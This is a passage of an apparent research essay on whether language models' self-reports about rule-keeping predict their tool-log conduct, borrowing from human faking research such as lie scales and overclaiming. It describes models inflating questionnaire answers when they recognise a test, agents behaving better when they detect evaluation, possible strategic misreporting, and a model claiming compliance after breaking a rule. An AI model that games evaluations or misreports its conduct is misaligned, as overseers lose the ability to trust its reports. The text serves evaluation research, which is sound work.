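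Refusals were even less useful for choosing between models. Llama refused most often in chat, but Gemma and Command R made fewer unsafe calls. Across the five models, the correlation between chat refusal rates and unsafe call rates was about 0.13. Models that refused more therefore tended to make slightly more unsafe calls, though five models are far too few to establish a trend. Differences in how often the models used tools also complicate this comparison. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

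The version of each request with tools also named the tools to use, while the chat version didn't mention any. In chat, some models may have refused to fetch patient records mainly because they had no access to them, rather than because of a rule. Both differences would make refusals look like a worse guide to conduct than they are. The study also used small and medium-sized open models, which may be less consistent than the best ones available now.

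### Are the questions too broad, or the models too alike?

Models' answers predict their conduct best when the conduct nearly repeats the question. For example, the models in Slama and colleagues' study recommended the donations they had said they preferred. Answers modestly predict the advice models give and the choices they make from a list, but predict the quality of their written work very little. Even a model's refusal of a request is a weak guide to whether it will carry out the same request through tool calls.

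Broad questions explain part of the mismatch. Neither a rating of one's own agreeableness nor a short portrait of someone who values security refers to a specific act, so the compatibility principle predicts weak results for Han and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and *Knowing But Not Doing*. The principle explains the other results less easily, because those studies matched questions to behavior more closely. Taubenfeld and colleagues built their dilemmas from the statements themselves, Rakshit and colleagues asked about the same dilemma on which the model then gave advice, and Gupta and colleagues compared two versions of one request. All three still found a poor or modest match. More specific questions would probably help, but there is little evidence so far that they would make answers a good substitute for recorded conduct.

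The similarity of models matters most to anyone choosing between them. Where models hardly differ, even an accurate questionnaire will produce a low correlation. Suppose a questionnaire would correlate at r with conduct in a varied group, and the models actually tested have only a fraction u of that group's spread in questionnaire scores. If the noise in conduct stays the same, the correlation among the tested models will be

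r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Halving the spread among models lowers a correlation of 0.5 to 0.28, and cutting the spread to a tenth lowers it to 0.06. The models in *Knowing But Not Doing* chose almost identically. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that on dilemmas that split people evenly, at least 83% of responses from ten models favoured the same option. Studies of models this similar provide little evidence about whether answers would rank models that do differ.

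Models with tools differ widely in how often they break rules. The share of runs with a forbidden or unsafe call varied several-fold between models in both refusal studies, and from under 1% to 66% for document rules in the Unfinished-Bench runs. But none of these studies asked the models beforehand how often they would break the rules, and the questionnaire studies mostly measured conduct that barely varies between models. The near-zero correlations in the literature are therefore weaker evidence against self-reports of rule-keeping than they appear to be, though they don't support using such self-reports either.

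### A study that would settle it

A test that compares models' answers about the customer-data rule with tool logs would be more informative if it asked the same models several kinds of question. In separate conversations, each model would rate a broad statement about confidentiality, predict how often it would send the file in a fully described case, and respond in chat to a request for the file. The agent runs would use at least two scaffolds, with the rule in the user's instruction in some runs and in a document in others.

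The researchers would have to report violations across all runs and, separately, among runs in which the agent did the work. Otherwise, a model that avoids tools would appear to follow the norms, and a questionnaire that only detected reluctance to use tools would appear valid. The researchers should also publish the gap between each forecast and the actual rate.

The main obstacle is the number of models needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance threshold, the study needs about 29 models, rising to about 47 for a correlation of 0.4 and 85 for 0.3. Models from one developer tend to behave alike, so it would actually need more. Running 47 models through the 97 Unfinished-Bench scenarios once, at the median length, would take about 1.2 billion tokens, which is a lot for an academic group but not for a large AI company.

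If the forecasts ranked the models well and the broad ratings did not, evaluators could screen agents with matched questions and then record fewer of them. If chat refusals ranked the models better than both, evaluators should drop the questionnaire and test whether agents refuse requests in chat. If none of these measures predicted the logged behavior among models this different, neither the breadth of the questions nor similarity between the models would explain the failure, and the case for scoring only observed conduct would be much stronger.

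## How far assessment inflates answers, and conduct

A model that says it would never send customer records outside the company may be describing itself accurately, or it may have recognised a test and given an answer that would score well. Job applicants are in a similar position, and psychologists have spent decades trying to measure how much they inflate their scores. Estimates of the share of applicants who do so range from about one in twenty to one in two, largely because the studies compare different things.

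### How much applicants raise their scores

In some experiments, researchers tell people to fake their answers. Viswesvaran and Ones pooled such experiments in 1999 and found that people told to look good scored about half a standard deviation higher than people told to be honest. When the same people took the test both ways, the difference was 0.7 standard deviations. These results show how far people can raise their scores, but real applicants may not raise theirs as much, since nobody has told them to and they might get caught.

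Comparisons of real applicants with non-applicants give smaller differences. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) pooled 33 such comparisons. Applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.11 higher on extraversion and 0.13 on openness. The pattern changed for some jobs, such as sales, which suggests that applicants mainly raise their scores on traits the job seems to need. The two groups may also differ for reasons other than faking. If a company hires the most conscientious applicants, its staff will have higher honest scores than the next batch of applicants, and comparing the two will understate the faking.

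An average difference doesn't show how many people caused it. A rise of 0.45 standard deviations could mean that every applicant exaggerates a little, or that 45% of them exaggerate by a full one while the rest are honest. To find out which, researchers have to test the same people twice.

Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007), in *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, studied 5,266 applicants who reapplied for the same job six months after the employer had rejected them. At most 5.2% improved their score on any given scale, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. The researchers concluded that faking is not a significant problem in real hiring. But the applicants wanted the job both times, so anyone who exaggerated equally each time would look consistent. The study shows that rejection rarely changes how people present themselves, but not whether they were honest to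 begin with. Tett and Simonet quote the researchers' summary as "all faking all the time", which fits Robert Hogan's view that test answers are always self-presentation.

Studies that retest people when they have less reason to fake find much more faking. Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, asked people who had taken a test when applying for a job to retake it honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores as applicants, depending on how large a change the researchers required. Donovan, Dwight and Schneider (2014), in *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures*, retested 162 pharmaceutical sales staff after they were hired and classed about half as having faked on at least one dimension of the test.

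Such a count can overstate faking. If a test has five dimensions and an independent 5% chance of error on each, 23% of honest people would be counted as fakers. Retesting only the people a company hired can also inflate the count, because high scores are partly due to luck, and high scorers tend to score lower the next time even if they answer honestly both times.

Other evidence suggests a figure below a half. Ellingson, Sackett and Connelly (2007), in *Personality assessment across selection and development contexts*, searched an assessment firm's database for people who had taken the same inventory twice. Some of the 713 had taken it once to get a job and once for professional development, and their scores showed only limited distortion. People may also want to look good in a development exercise, however, so that baseline is not necessarily honest. Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues (2024),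 in *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data*, cite a survey that let people admit to exaggeration without revealing their individual answers, which estimated that 32% of US applicants exaggerate their good qualities. Around a third is therefore plausible, though people vary a lot in how much they exaggerate.

*Whoever You Want Me to Be* (McGee and McGee, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which a reward changed how people ranked on a personality questionnaire. Participants first received $7 to fill in the questionnaire. About a week later, they saw a job advertisement and were offered a $25 bonus for whoever fitted it best. When the advertisement called for an extrovert, extroversion scores from the two sessions had a correlation of only 0.38. Someone in the top half with the bonus at stake had about a 62% chance of having been in the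 top half without it. Participants with higher IQs also got higher extroversion scores in this version, so the test partly measured how well people could work out what the employer wanted. Only one person could win the bonus, so the experiment rewarded exaggeration more than most jobs do.

### How a valid test can select the wrong people

Inflation can fill a shortlist with inflaters while barely affecting the correlation between scores and conduct. Suppose that honest scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and follow a bell curve. One respondent in five adds a full standard deviation, and the employer accepts everyone who scores above 1.5. An honest respondent has a 6.7% chance of passing. An inflater needs an honest score of only 0.5, which gives a 30.9% chance. The share of inflaters among those who pass is

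0.2 × 0.309 / (0.2 × 0.309 + 0.8 × 0.067) ≈ 0.54

So 54% of those who pass have inflated their scores, and 42% of those who pass would have failed with an honest score.

Inflation adds 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to the scores' original variance of 1. If the people who inflate behave no better or worse than others with the same honest score, the correlation with conduct is multiplied by 1/√1.16, or about 0.93. A test's validity would fall only from 0.40 to 0.37, but the inflaters are concentrated among the top scorers.

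| Score needed to pass | Share of respondents who pass | Inflaters among those who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 23% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 54% |
| 2.0 | 5% | 64% |

A higher passing score makes the problem worse. A company that picked the top scorer from a dozen such respondents would choose an inflater about half the time. It would still do far better than choosing at random, because the honest scores of people who pass at 1.5 also average about 1.5.

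Real applicants can show the same pattern. Rosse, Stecher and colleagues ranked 162 applicants for jobs at a Colorado ski resort by their conscientiousness scores (*The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, 1998). Twenty-one of them, or 13%, had extreme scores on a scale meant to detect deliberate distortion. If the resort had hired only the eight applicants who scored highest on conscientiousness, seven would have come from this group. If it had hired the top half, 23% of those hired would have. Scales for detecting distortion partly measure real conscientiousness, so seven out of eight probably overstates the problem. In the Los Angeles Times' *Who's More Motivated to Fake It on a Personality Test*, Rosse added that weaker candidates gain the most from faking, because strong ones have little room to improve their scores.

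Boyce (2005), in *An Investigation of Faking*, tested about 150 theme park employees, first as applicants and then in confidence after the park had hired them. Their rank order could change between the two tests, but there was no clear loss of validity, though a sample of that size could easily miss a modest loss. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues used 80 pairs of samples in *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*. They found that when respondents had a reason to fake, tests kept only 64% to 72% of the validity they had when respondents answered honestly.

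That drop is larger than in the example above, possibly because people who fake also tend to perform worse, as Donovan and colleagues found among the sales staff. This problem seems especially likely to affect a test of norm adherence, since lying to pass it breaks a norm.

### Models that recognise a personality test

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) showed early on that language models shift their answers too. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, they gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire, varying the number of questions per prompt. Each batch started a new conversation, so a model that saw a single question had little sign that it was taking a personality test. As the batches grew from one question to 20, GPT-4's answers moved towards the desirable end of all five traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations.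 On the five-point scale, its conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02.

All eight models shifted in the desirable direction. When the batches grew from one question to ten, the average shift ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. The larger and newer models generally shifted more and were better at recognising the test. After seeing five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could tell that they came from a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5.

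When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers to single questions shifted about as much as when it saw five questions at once. The shift therefore doesn't require a longer batch, which might change answers for other reasons, such as a model keeping to the pattern of its previous answers. A habit of agreeing with every statement doesn't fully explain the shift either, since wording all the items in reverse only reduced it to 0.54 standard deviations.

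Answers can become more favourable without becoming less accurate. Salecha and colleagues did not measure conduct, so they could not check which set of answers was more accurate. Several of GPT-4's single-question scores were close to the middle of the scale, where a noncommittal respondent would also score. Moving to batches of ten raised GPT-4's scores by almost 0.9 standard deviations more than Llama 2's. Whichever set of answers is more accurate, ranking the two models on a normal questionnaire would therefore partly rank them on how they react to tests.

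These models are several generations old, and the method may not work on their successors. A model that recognises a personality item on sight could inflate its answer to one question as much as its answers to 20, and the comparison would wrongly show no bias. Later work by Song, Choi and colleagues, using a different design, also suggests bias, because disguising what the items measured brought models' scores somewhat closer to their replies.

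### Where a flattering answer comes from

Whether or not a model has noticed that it is being tested, training towards approved answers may lead it to say that it would protect customer records. If the same training has also made the model careful with records, the answer is both flattering and correct.

Developers train and instruct models to act as a helpful, honest assistant, so a model may also answer in character and report what such an assistant would do. Some people fake in a similar way. In *Faking in Self‐Report Personality Scales*, Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025) analysed 533 accounts by people told to fake a personality scale, some of whom described role-playing. Tett and Simonet use the term "reactive responding" for applicants giving whatever answer an employer seems to want, without considering whether it is true of themselves. Reactive responding may be the closest human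 parallel to the shift in GPT-4's answers, because nobody had offered the model anything for a good score.

Strategic misreporting requires much more of a model. It has to recognise the assessment, expect its answers to have consequences and choose answers that lead to the ones it prefers. Participants in the study by Röhner and colleagues also described ways of avoiding detection. A strategic model might try to avoid detection too, perhaps by admitting to a few harmless faults.

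An evaluator can at least partly separate these sources by changing which answer is rewarded. In one version of McGee and McGee's experiment, the advertisement called for an introvert, so the usual flattering answers about being outgoing would no longer win the bonus. Similarly, an evaluator could tell a model that the company will withdraw the most cautious models because they refuse too much work. The table shows the expected changes in answers about the customer-data rule.

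| Source of the flattering answer | Told to answer as a careless assistant | Told that cautious models will be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Training towards approved answers | Little change | Little change |
| Role-playing an ideal assistant | Much less careful answers | Little change |
| Strategic misreporting | Depends on what the model expects to follow | Less careful answers, if the model prefers to stay in use |

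The results would not be conclusive, because a model's answers probably have more than one source. A warning about withdrawal could prompt the model to imitate self-protective machines in fiction. There is already some evidence that role-play contributes. When Han and colleagues told models to adopt certain personalities, the models' self-ratings changed much more than their conduct.

How an evaluator can correct inflated scores depends on what inflated them. If training raises every model's answers by a similar amount, the evaluator can subtract that amount, as long as the scores haven't reached the top of the scale. If a model is playing a role, its answers may change whenever a customer rewrites the system prompt. A strategic model could adjust its answers to whatever correction it expects.

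### Scores at the top of the scale

As Seitz and colleagues explain, inflation would not affect the ranking if everyone added the same amount and the scale had no upper limit. Questionnaire scales do have a limit. Suppose honest scores on a five-point scale have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If every model adds one point, 16% of models reach the maximum. At 1.5 points half of them do, and at two points 84% do. All the models at the maximum are tied, including those a buyer would most want to tell apart, even if some leak records ten times as often as others.

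Low scores can still be informative. Tett and Simonet quote Murphy, one of the former journal editors who discussed personality tests in hiring, as saying he worried more about applicants who fail to fake than about those who do. Murphy reasoned that people who know what answer they are supposed to give, and can't or won't give it, may lack a useful social skill. A model that says it would send the records when every other model says it wouldn't deserves a closer look. Its answer might just be more candid than the rest, though, and rejecting the model for that answer would favour models whose answers hide their faults.

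### Conduct under observation

Recorded conduct can also be better than usual. In a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers, the psychologists Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli distinguished typical performance, which is how people work on an ordinary day, from maximum performance. People reach maximum performance when they know someone is assessing them, accept that they should do their best and have to keep it up only briefly. The cashiers' speed in a short test was a poor guide to their usual speed.

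If an agent recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, its test runs may measure something closer to its maximum performance. Developers now discuss evaluation awareness in system cards, the reports they publish about new models, and commonly measure it by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test. These counts can miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing that it has. They also don't show that the model would have acted differently if it had thought the situation was real.

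If recognition does change conduct, agents that are better at spotting tests will get better scores than they deserve. The figures below are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule when it takes the work for real | 20% of runs | 10% of runs |
| Breaks the rule when it recognises a test | 2% of runs | 2% of runs |
| Recognises the evaluator's runs as tests | 80% of runs | 10% of runs |
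| Violation rate that the evaluator records | 5.6% | 9.2% |

The evaluator would choose agent A, which breaks the rule twice as often in real work. Adding the same safety margin to every agent's violation rate would not correct the ranking. Some agents' rates might even need to be lowered, because an agent that concludes the customer records are invented could decide that sending them does no harm.

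Good conduct is harder to fake than a good answer, because the agent has to keep the rule. Half of the models in Unfinished-Bench often broke rules from documents, so if they recognised the scenarios as tests, recognising them was not enough to make them comply. Their conduct still clearly separated them from the more careful half. A clean test record shows that an agent can keep a rule, but the agent may not keep it at other times. A violation is worrying whether or not the agent recognised the test, because an agent that breaks a rule when it believes it is being watched has little reason to keep it when it is not.

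### Telling inflation from true adherence

The GPT-4 result lacks a record of conduct. An evaluator could ask a group of models about the customer-data rule twice, once in a single question with no sign of a test and once in a long, titled questionnaire, and compare both sets of answers with the violations in the same models' tool logs. If the answers to the single question predict the violations better, the questionnaire has inflated the scores in a way that hides real differences. If the questionnaire answers predict them better, the answers to the single question were probably noncommittal, and the "desirable" shift brought the models' answers closer to how they behave.

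Another check is to give the model a reason to be accurate. McGee and McGee told one group that they would lose their chance of the bonus if their answers differed too much from those they had given a week earlier. This group misrepresented themselves considerably less, and their scores with and without the bonus correlated more highly than in any other group. An evaluator could tell a model that its forecasts will be compared with its tool logs. If it then forecasts more violations, and the new forecasts also match the logs better from one situation to another, its earlier answers left out information it had. If its forecasts rise by about the same amount in every situation, it may only have switched to a more modest style.

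An evaluator can check for inflated conduct by building two versions of a task and removing the signs of a test from one, such as placeholder company names, an implausibly tidy inbox or an overly convenient temptation. A higher violation rate in the more realistic version would suggest that the agent behaves better when it recognises a test. Equal rates would suggest that it follows the rule equally well in both, but only if it took the realistic version for ordinary work. To test this, the evaluator could mix transcripts of the realistic version with transcripts of real work and ask the model to tell them apart. If it does so easily, equal violation rates may only mean that the agent recognised both versions as tests.

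The logs of an agent's ordinary work over several weeks are the best evidence of its typical conduct. But most tasks give an agent no reason to break a given rule, so a low overall violation rate may show only that the agent was rarely tempted. The evaluator should pick out the tasks where the rule got in the way of finishing the work, and compare the violation rate on those tasks with the rate in similar tests.

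## Lie scales and other checks for distorted answers

Checking questionnaire answers against weeks of logs is slow, so psychologists have long looked for a check they could build into the questionnaire. The oldest such check is the lie scale, a set of trap items mixed in with the ordinary ones. An employer's version might include "I have never put off a dull task" and "I read every contract in full before I sign it". People approve of such behaviour, but hardly anyone manages it all the time. An applicant who answers "true" to a dozen of these items has probably exaggerated, and may have done so on the rest of the questionnaire too.

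### How psychologists built the scales

The most famous lie scales are part of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire from the 1940s that clinicians use to assess mental disorders. Its L scale (for "lie") consists of items like the two above. Many people can see what such items are for, so the MMPI also has a subtler K scale. Its developers chose items that psychiatric patients with misleadingly normal results answered differently from patients whose results showed their illness.

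Someone with a high K score is probably playing down their problems. The K correction therefore adds a fraction of the K score to five of the inventory's measures of disorder, from a fifth for mania to the full score for schizophrenia. If two patients report the same symptoms, the more defensive one gets the higher score on those measures.

Crowne and Marlowe (1960), in *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, wanted a scale suited to people without psychiatric problems. An earlier scale had asked about symptoms such as disturbed sleep, and most students could get a high score on it by truthfully denying them. Crowne and Marlowe instead chose behaviours unrelated to illness that people approve of but rarely keep up. They wrote 50 items, dropped three because their ten judges disagreed about which answer was flattering, and kept the 33 that best separated high scorers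 from low scorers in a trial with 76 students.

A respondent earns a point for answering "true" to "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" and "false" to "I like to gossip at times". Eighteen items give the point for "true" and 15 for "false", so agreeing with everything doesn't produce a high score. In a sample of 120 students, the average score was 13.7 out of 33, so ordinary students with nothing at stake gave the supposedly improbable answer about two times in five.

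The psychologist Delroy Paulhus later distinguished two possible reasons for a high score. Impression management is a deliberate attempt to look good to others, while self-deceptive enhancement is a sincere but inflated view of oneself. Paulhus's inventory measures them with separate items and counts only the most extreme answers, on the theory that these are most likely to be distorted. A warning about getting caught might deter impression management but can't deter someone who believes the flattering answer.

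### When a correction helps

A tester who has a lie score for each respondent can discard the questionnaires of high scorers or adjust everyone's results. Both methods rest on the assumption, stated in the Wikipedia article *Social-desirability bias*, that people who give flattering answers on the lie scale also do so everywhere else.

To see what an adjustment does, put the self-report S, the conduct B and the lie score L on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The part of S that L predicts is r_SL × L, where r_SL is the correlation between them. Subtracting it leaves a corrected self-report whose covariance with conduct is r_SB − r_BL × r_SL and whose variance is 1 − r_SL². Its correlation with conduct is therefore

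(r_SB − r_BL × r_SL) / √(1 − r_SL²)

Suppose the questionnaire correlates 0.25 with conduct and 0.30 with the lie scale. The result then depends on how lie scores relate to conduct.

| Correlation of lie scores with good conduct | Validity after correction | Chance that a top-half scorer is in the top half on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.309 | 60% |
| 0 | 0.262 | 58% |
| 0.04 | 0.249 | 58% |
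| 0.15 | 0.215 | 57% |

Without any correction, the validity is 0.25 and the chance is 58%. If lie scores have nothing to do with conduct, the correction removes only noise, and the questionnaire improves very slightly. If people with high lie scores also behave better, the correction throws away useful information. The break-even point is a correlation between lie scores and conduct of

r_SB × (1 − √(1 − r_SL²)) / r_SL

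which is 0.038 here. A lie scale that measures even a little real virtue will therefore make the questionnaire worse. A worthwhile improvement requires people with high lie scores to behave noticeably worse than others.

The correction can still change who gets the job. In this example, corrected and uncorrected scores correlate 0.95, but if both follow a bell curve, about one in five people in the top 10% would lose their place. Neil Christiansen and colleagues found this pattern in 1994 with the correction built into the 16PF, a widely used personality inventory. The correction had little effect on how well the test predicted performance, but an employer who applied it would have hired different people.

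### Honest people with high lie scores

*The right person for the job?*, an article in The Conversation by the editors of a book on faking, explains that lie scales flag virtuous people as well as fakers, because some people really do pick up all their litter and never swear. Suppose one applicant in five exaggerates, and a lie scale flags 60% of the exaggerators and 15% of the honest applicants. Half of the people it flags will be honest, and they are likely to be unusually scrupulous. The editors advise employers never to exclude anyone for a high lie score, though employers might offer a retest.

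Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) note that studies have failed to find that correcting people's self-ratings for their lie-scale scores brings those ratings closer to how others see them. The correction should have this effect if lie scales measured only exaggeration. In the most influential test, *Social desirability scales*, McCrae and Costa (1983) compared how 215 people described themselves with how their husbands or wives described them. Agreement between the couples mostly fell when the self-descriptions were corrected with the Marlowe-Crowne scale and another lie scale.

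For neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress, the correlation between the two descriptions fell from 0.58 to 0.49. Self-rated neuroticism correlated −0.49 with the Marlowe-Crowne scale. By the formula, a fall of that size implies that lie scores correlated about −0.31 with spouse-rated neuroticism. Spouses therefore tended to rate people whose answers looked too good to be true as calmer than average.

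Defenders of lie scales reply that spouses flatter too. In *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings*, Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues (2019) studied 70 couples. One partner rated themselves, the other rated them too, and both completed the Marlowe-Crowne scale. The higher the second partner scored on that scale, the more conscientious (correlation 0.33) and less neurotic (−0.27) they rated the first. If both partners flatter, their ratings agree partly because both are inflated, and correcting one rating removes some of that false agreement. The fall from 0.58 to 0.49 would then not be evidence against the scale. Vésteinsdóttir and colleagues add that McCrae and Costa's volunteers answered anonymously and, unlike job applicants, had no reason to distort their answers.

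This reply weakens McCrae and Costa's test, but it doesn't show that a correction works, and 70 couples were too few to find out. The correlations might also arise because conscientious people tend to marry each other, so that a rater's high lie score reflects real conscientiousness that both partners share. Tool logs avoid this dispute because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent.

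Studies of people's work come closer to that. Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss (1996), in *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection*, pooled the research and found that lie scales did not predict job performance or counterproductive behaviour. Scores on the scales did reflect real differences in emotional stability and conscientiousness, and removing their influence did not change how well personality tests predicted job performance. A scale can measure some conscientiousness and still not predict performance, because both correlations are small. In the study of couples, self-rated conscientiousness correlated 0.29 with lie scores, and it correlates only about 0.12 with job performance. If nothing else connects lie scores to performance, the two should correlate at 0.29 × 0.12, or about 0.03.

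*Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) compared people's scores on lie scales with how generously or cooperatively they played economic games. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum of money to share with another. Across 41 samples with 8,980 participants, lie scores correlated 0.04 with generous or cooperative play. The correlation was 0.07 when the money was imaginary and 0.02 when it was real.

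Lanz and colleagues argue that a scale of pure exaggeration should correlate negatively with generosity and a scale of real virtue positively, so a correlation near zero suggests a mixture of the two. But exaggeration might be unrelated to generosity, in which case a scale measuring only exaggeration would also give a correlation near zero. The formula makes this disagreement less important for anyone deciding whether to correct self-reports for lie scores. With the validities in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.04 between lie scores and conduct is almost exactly the point at which correcting neither helps nor hurts.

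Two other studies support the mixed explanation. In one, described by Lanz and colleagues, Müller and Moshagen had 460 people play the dictator game with both imaginary and real money. People with higher impression management scores showed a larger gap between their generosity with imaginary money and with real money, as exaggerators would, but they also cheated less in a separate task. *Substance and style in socially desirable responding* reports on army officer trainees who took such scales as applicants and again three years later. Their scores were generally higher when they were applying, but the same people tended to score high both times.

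The cheating result is the most awkward for scoring norm adherence, because an evaluator who marked people down for high impression management scores would have penalized the more honest group.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

A tester can be certain that an applicant lacks an invented skill, but can't check whether the applicant has ever sworn. In 1984 Anderson, Warner and Spencer were among the first to use invented skills to check job applicants' answers. A list of office tasks might include "preparing invoices", "filing tax returns" and the invented "reverse-indexing a ledger". People who claimed experience of invented tasks did worse on objective tests of their performance.

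Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, turned the idea into a general questionnaire. Respondents rate how familiar they are with 150 names, events and products in ten categories, and 30 of the items don't exist. Counting claims to know invented items is not enough, because some people are readier than others to say that anything sounds familiar, and the real items carry information about this too. Paulhus and colleagues therefore borrowed two measures from signal detection theory, which engineers developed to study how well operators pick out real signals from noise. If H is the share of real items that someone claims to know and F the share of invented ones, then

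accuracy = z(H) − z(F)

overclaiming = [z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Someone who claims 90% of the real items and 50% of the invented ones has an accuracy of 1.28 and an overclaiming score of 0.64. Someone who claims 50% and 10% has the same accuracy but an overclaiming score of −0.64. They know equally much, and one of them is much quicker to claim it.

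The technique worked in their experiments even when they warned people about the invented items or told them to fake. Later results were mixed. In *Assessing and Preventing Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, Feeney compared 12 signs of faking in people who had answered both as applicants and as non-applicants, and found invented items ineffective.

Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019), in *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, think the mixed results depend on whether the invented items suit the job. Pretending to know an obscure historical event won't help someone get a job in a shop, though it might help them get into university. The researchers had 252 people take a personality test twice, once honestly and once as if applying to be an accounts clerk, in either order. People who overclaimed knowledge relevant to the job also inflated their personality scores more, with a correlation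 of 0.39, compared with 0.27 for irrelevant knowledge. How much people overclaimed on the relevant items when told to be honest was unrelated to how much they inflated their scores.

The correlation of 0.39 may overstate how well the technique works, because the same people were acting as applicants on both tests. A further experiment by Dunlop and colleagues is more useful to an evaluator. They put 259 people through a realistic mock selection, and those who overclaimed during it were more likely to misbehave afterwards. If that holds elsewhere, overclaiming belongs in the top row of the earlier table, where a correction helps, and could itself serve as a warning sign.

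### Consistency and response times

Another check is to ask the same thing twice in different words and look for contradictions. This catches people who answer carelessly, but a competent faker gives the flattering answer both times. Feeney tested two measures based on how answers vary together, and neither detected faking.

Language models pass consistency checks easily. In the study by Salecha and colleagues, models' answers to items about the same trait were consistent, with reliabilities above 0.8, even though the answers shifted towards what was desirable. The shift was about as large when the items were paraphrased. An evaluator who asked about customer records in five different ways might get five matching answers and learn only that the model recognises the approved answer however the question is worded.

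Psychologists have also timed people's answers. One theory is that inventing an answer takes longer than remembering the truth, and another is that fakers answer faster because they only have to consider what looks good. Because these theories predict opposite results, an unusual response time is hard to interpret even in people.

A model's response time depends mostly on the length of its reply and how busy the servers are. Answering with a single digit takes about the same amount of computation whether or not the digit is accurate. A model that reasons in writing first might write more when it is weighing how an answer will look, but it will also write more when the question is hard. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities could see whether they were split between a 4 and a 5, which would show how settled the answer is but not how honest it is.

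Counting extreme answers worked better in people, according to Feeney. It is unlikely to help when scoring models on a norm, because careful models may give extreme answers too.

### Giving lie scales to a model

Models give answers to rating items that flatter themselves. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) measured large effects in nine models and reduced them with a forced-choice format. Detecting the distortion with a lie scale is much harder because lie scales rely on facts about human lives.

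The statement "I have never been late for an appointment" has no straightforward answer for a model. "True" is correct in the sense that a model has never had an appointment, and "false" means inventing a past. The Marlowe-Crowne scale includes items about table manners, car safety and sneaking into the cinema, so a model's total score would partly reflect how it handles questions that don't apply to it. A model playing a human character might get a normal score by making up ordinary faults.

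Other items do apply to models, such as the one about being courteous to disagreeable people. But developers train models to stay polite to rude users, and a model that always does so raises its lie score by answering truthfully, just as a person who never drops litter does.

Models have probably also seen the items, because Crowne and Marlowe printed all 33 with the scoring key and researchers have reproduced them ever since. A strategic model that recognises the scale could easily fake a normal score, so evaluators would need new items that they keep private.

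Questions about invented facts avoid the problem of life history, but they must also be kept secret. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that made-up cities and words from novels and films often appear in training data, so a model's claim to recognize one may be true. The evaluator should therefore write new items and replace them once they are published.

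A model may claim to know an invented item for reasons other than self-promotion. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) presents models with invented experts and concepts, such as a "Mercer-Higgins exception" in ethics. A model might go along with one because it guesses from the sound of the name, or because it tends to avoid contradicting the user. The study lists as future work a test of whether the kind of fabrication affects which of these is happening.

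An evaluator could separate these causes by adapting the design that Dunlop and colleagues used with people. The evaluator would ask the model whether it recognises invented data-protection standards and invented moth species, once as a plain quiz and once after saying that the company wants an agent who knows data protection. A model that is guessing should claim to recognise about as many standards as moths both times. A model that is promoting itself should claim more of the standards when the job calls for that knowledge, but about the same number of moths. To detect deference, the evaluator could compare neutral questions with ones in which the user insists that the standard exists.

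Even a well-designed check would be hard to turn into a correction. In the earlier example, the correction helped only if the correlation between lie scores and good conduct was below 0.038. With 25 models, a correlation near zero has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.40 to 0.40, so an evaluator couldn't tell whether the correction was improving the scores or making them worse.

### Lie items with a true answer

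A lie item for models needs a flattering answer that is false for every model taking the test, and tool logs can provide one. Agents make many ordinary mistakes unrelated to rule-breaking, such as passing the wrong argument to a tool, misreading a date or reporting that they have tested code when they haven't. Evaluators usually already have logs of such mistakes from capability tests.

Suppose an evaluator finds in the logs that every agent under consideration reports unfinished steps as finished in at least 5% of long tasks. The statement "When I work as an agent, I never report a step as finished unless it is" could then serve as a lie item, because any of these agents that agreed with it would be answering falsely. The evaluator would write 20 or 30 such items about different mistakes, mix them with the questions about customer records and check each answer against that model's own logs.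 The Marlowe-Crowne scale already has a similar item about always being willing to admit mistakes, and an evaluator can check whether a model does admit them. Gemma 4 26B often claimed compliance after breaking a rule, so it could not truthfully agree with that item.

Asking for a number instead of "true" or "false" lets an evaluator see how far each agent understates its faults. The figures below are invented.

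| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Says it reports unfinished steps as finished | 1% of tasks | 8% of tasks |
| Does so in its logs | 10% of tasks | 10% of tasks |
| Forecasts that it would send the customer records | 2% of cases | 4% of cases |
| Forecast adjusted by the same factor | 20% of cases | 5% of cases |

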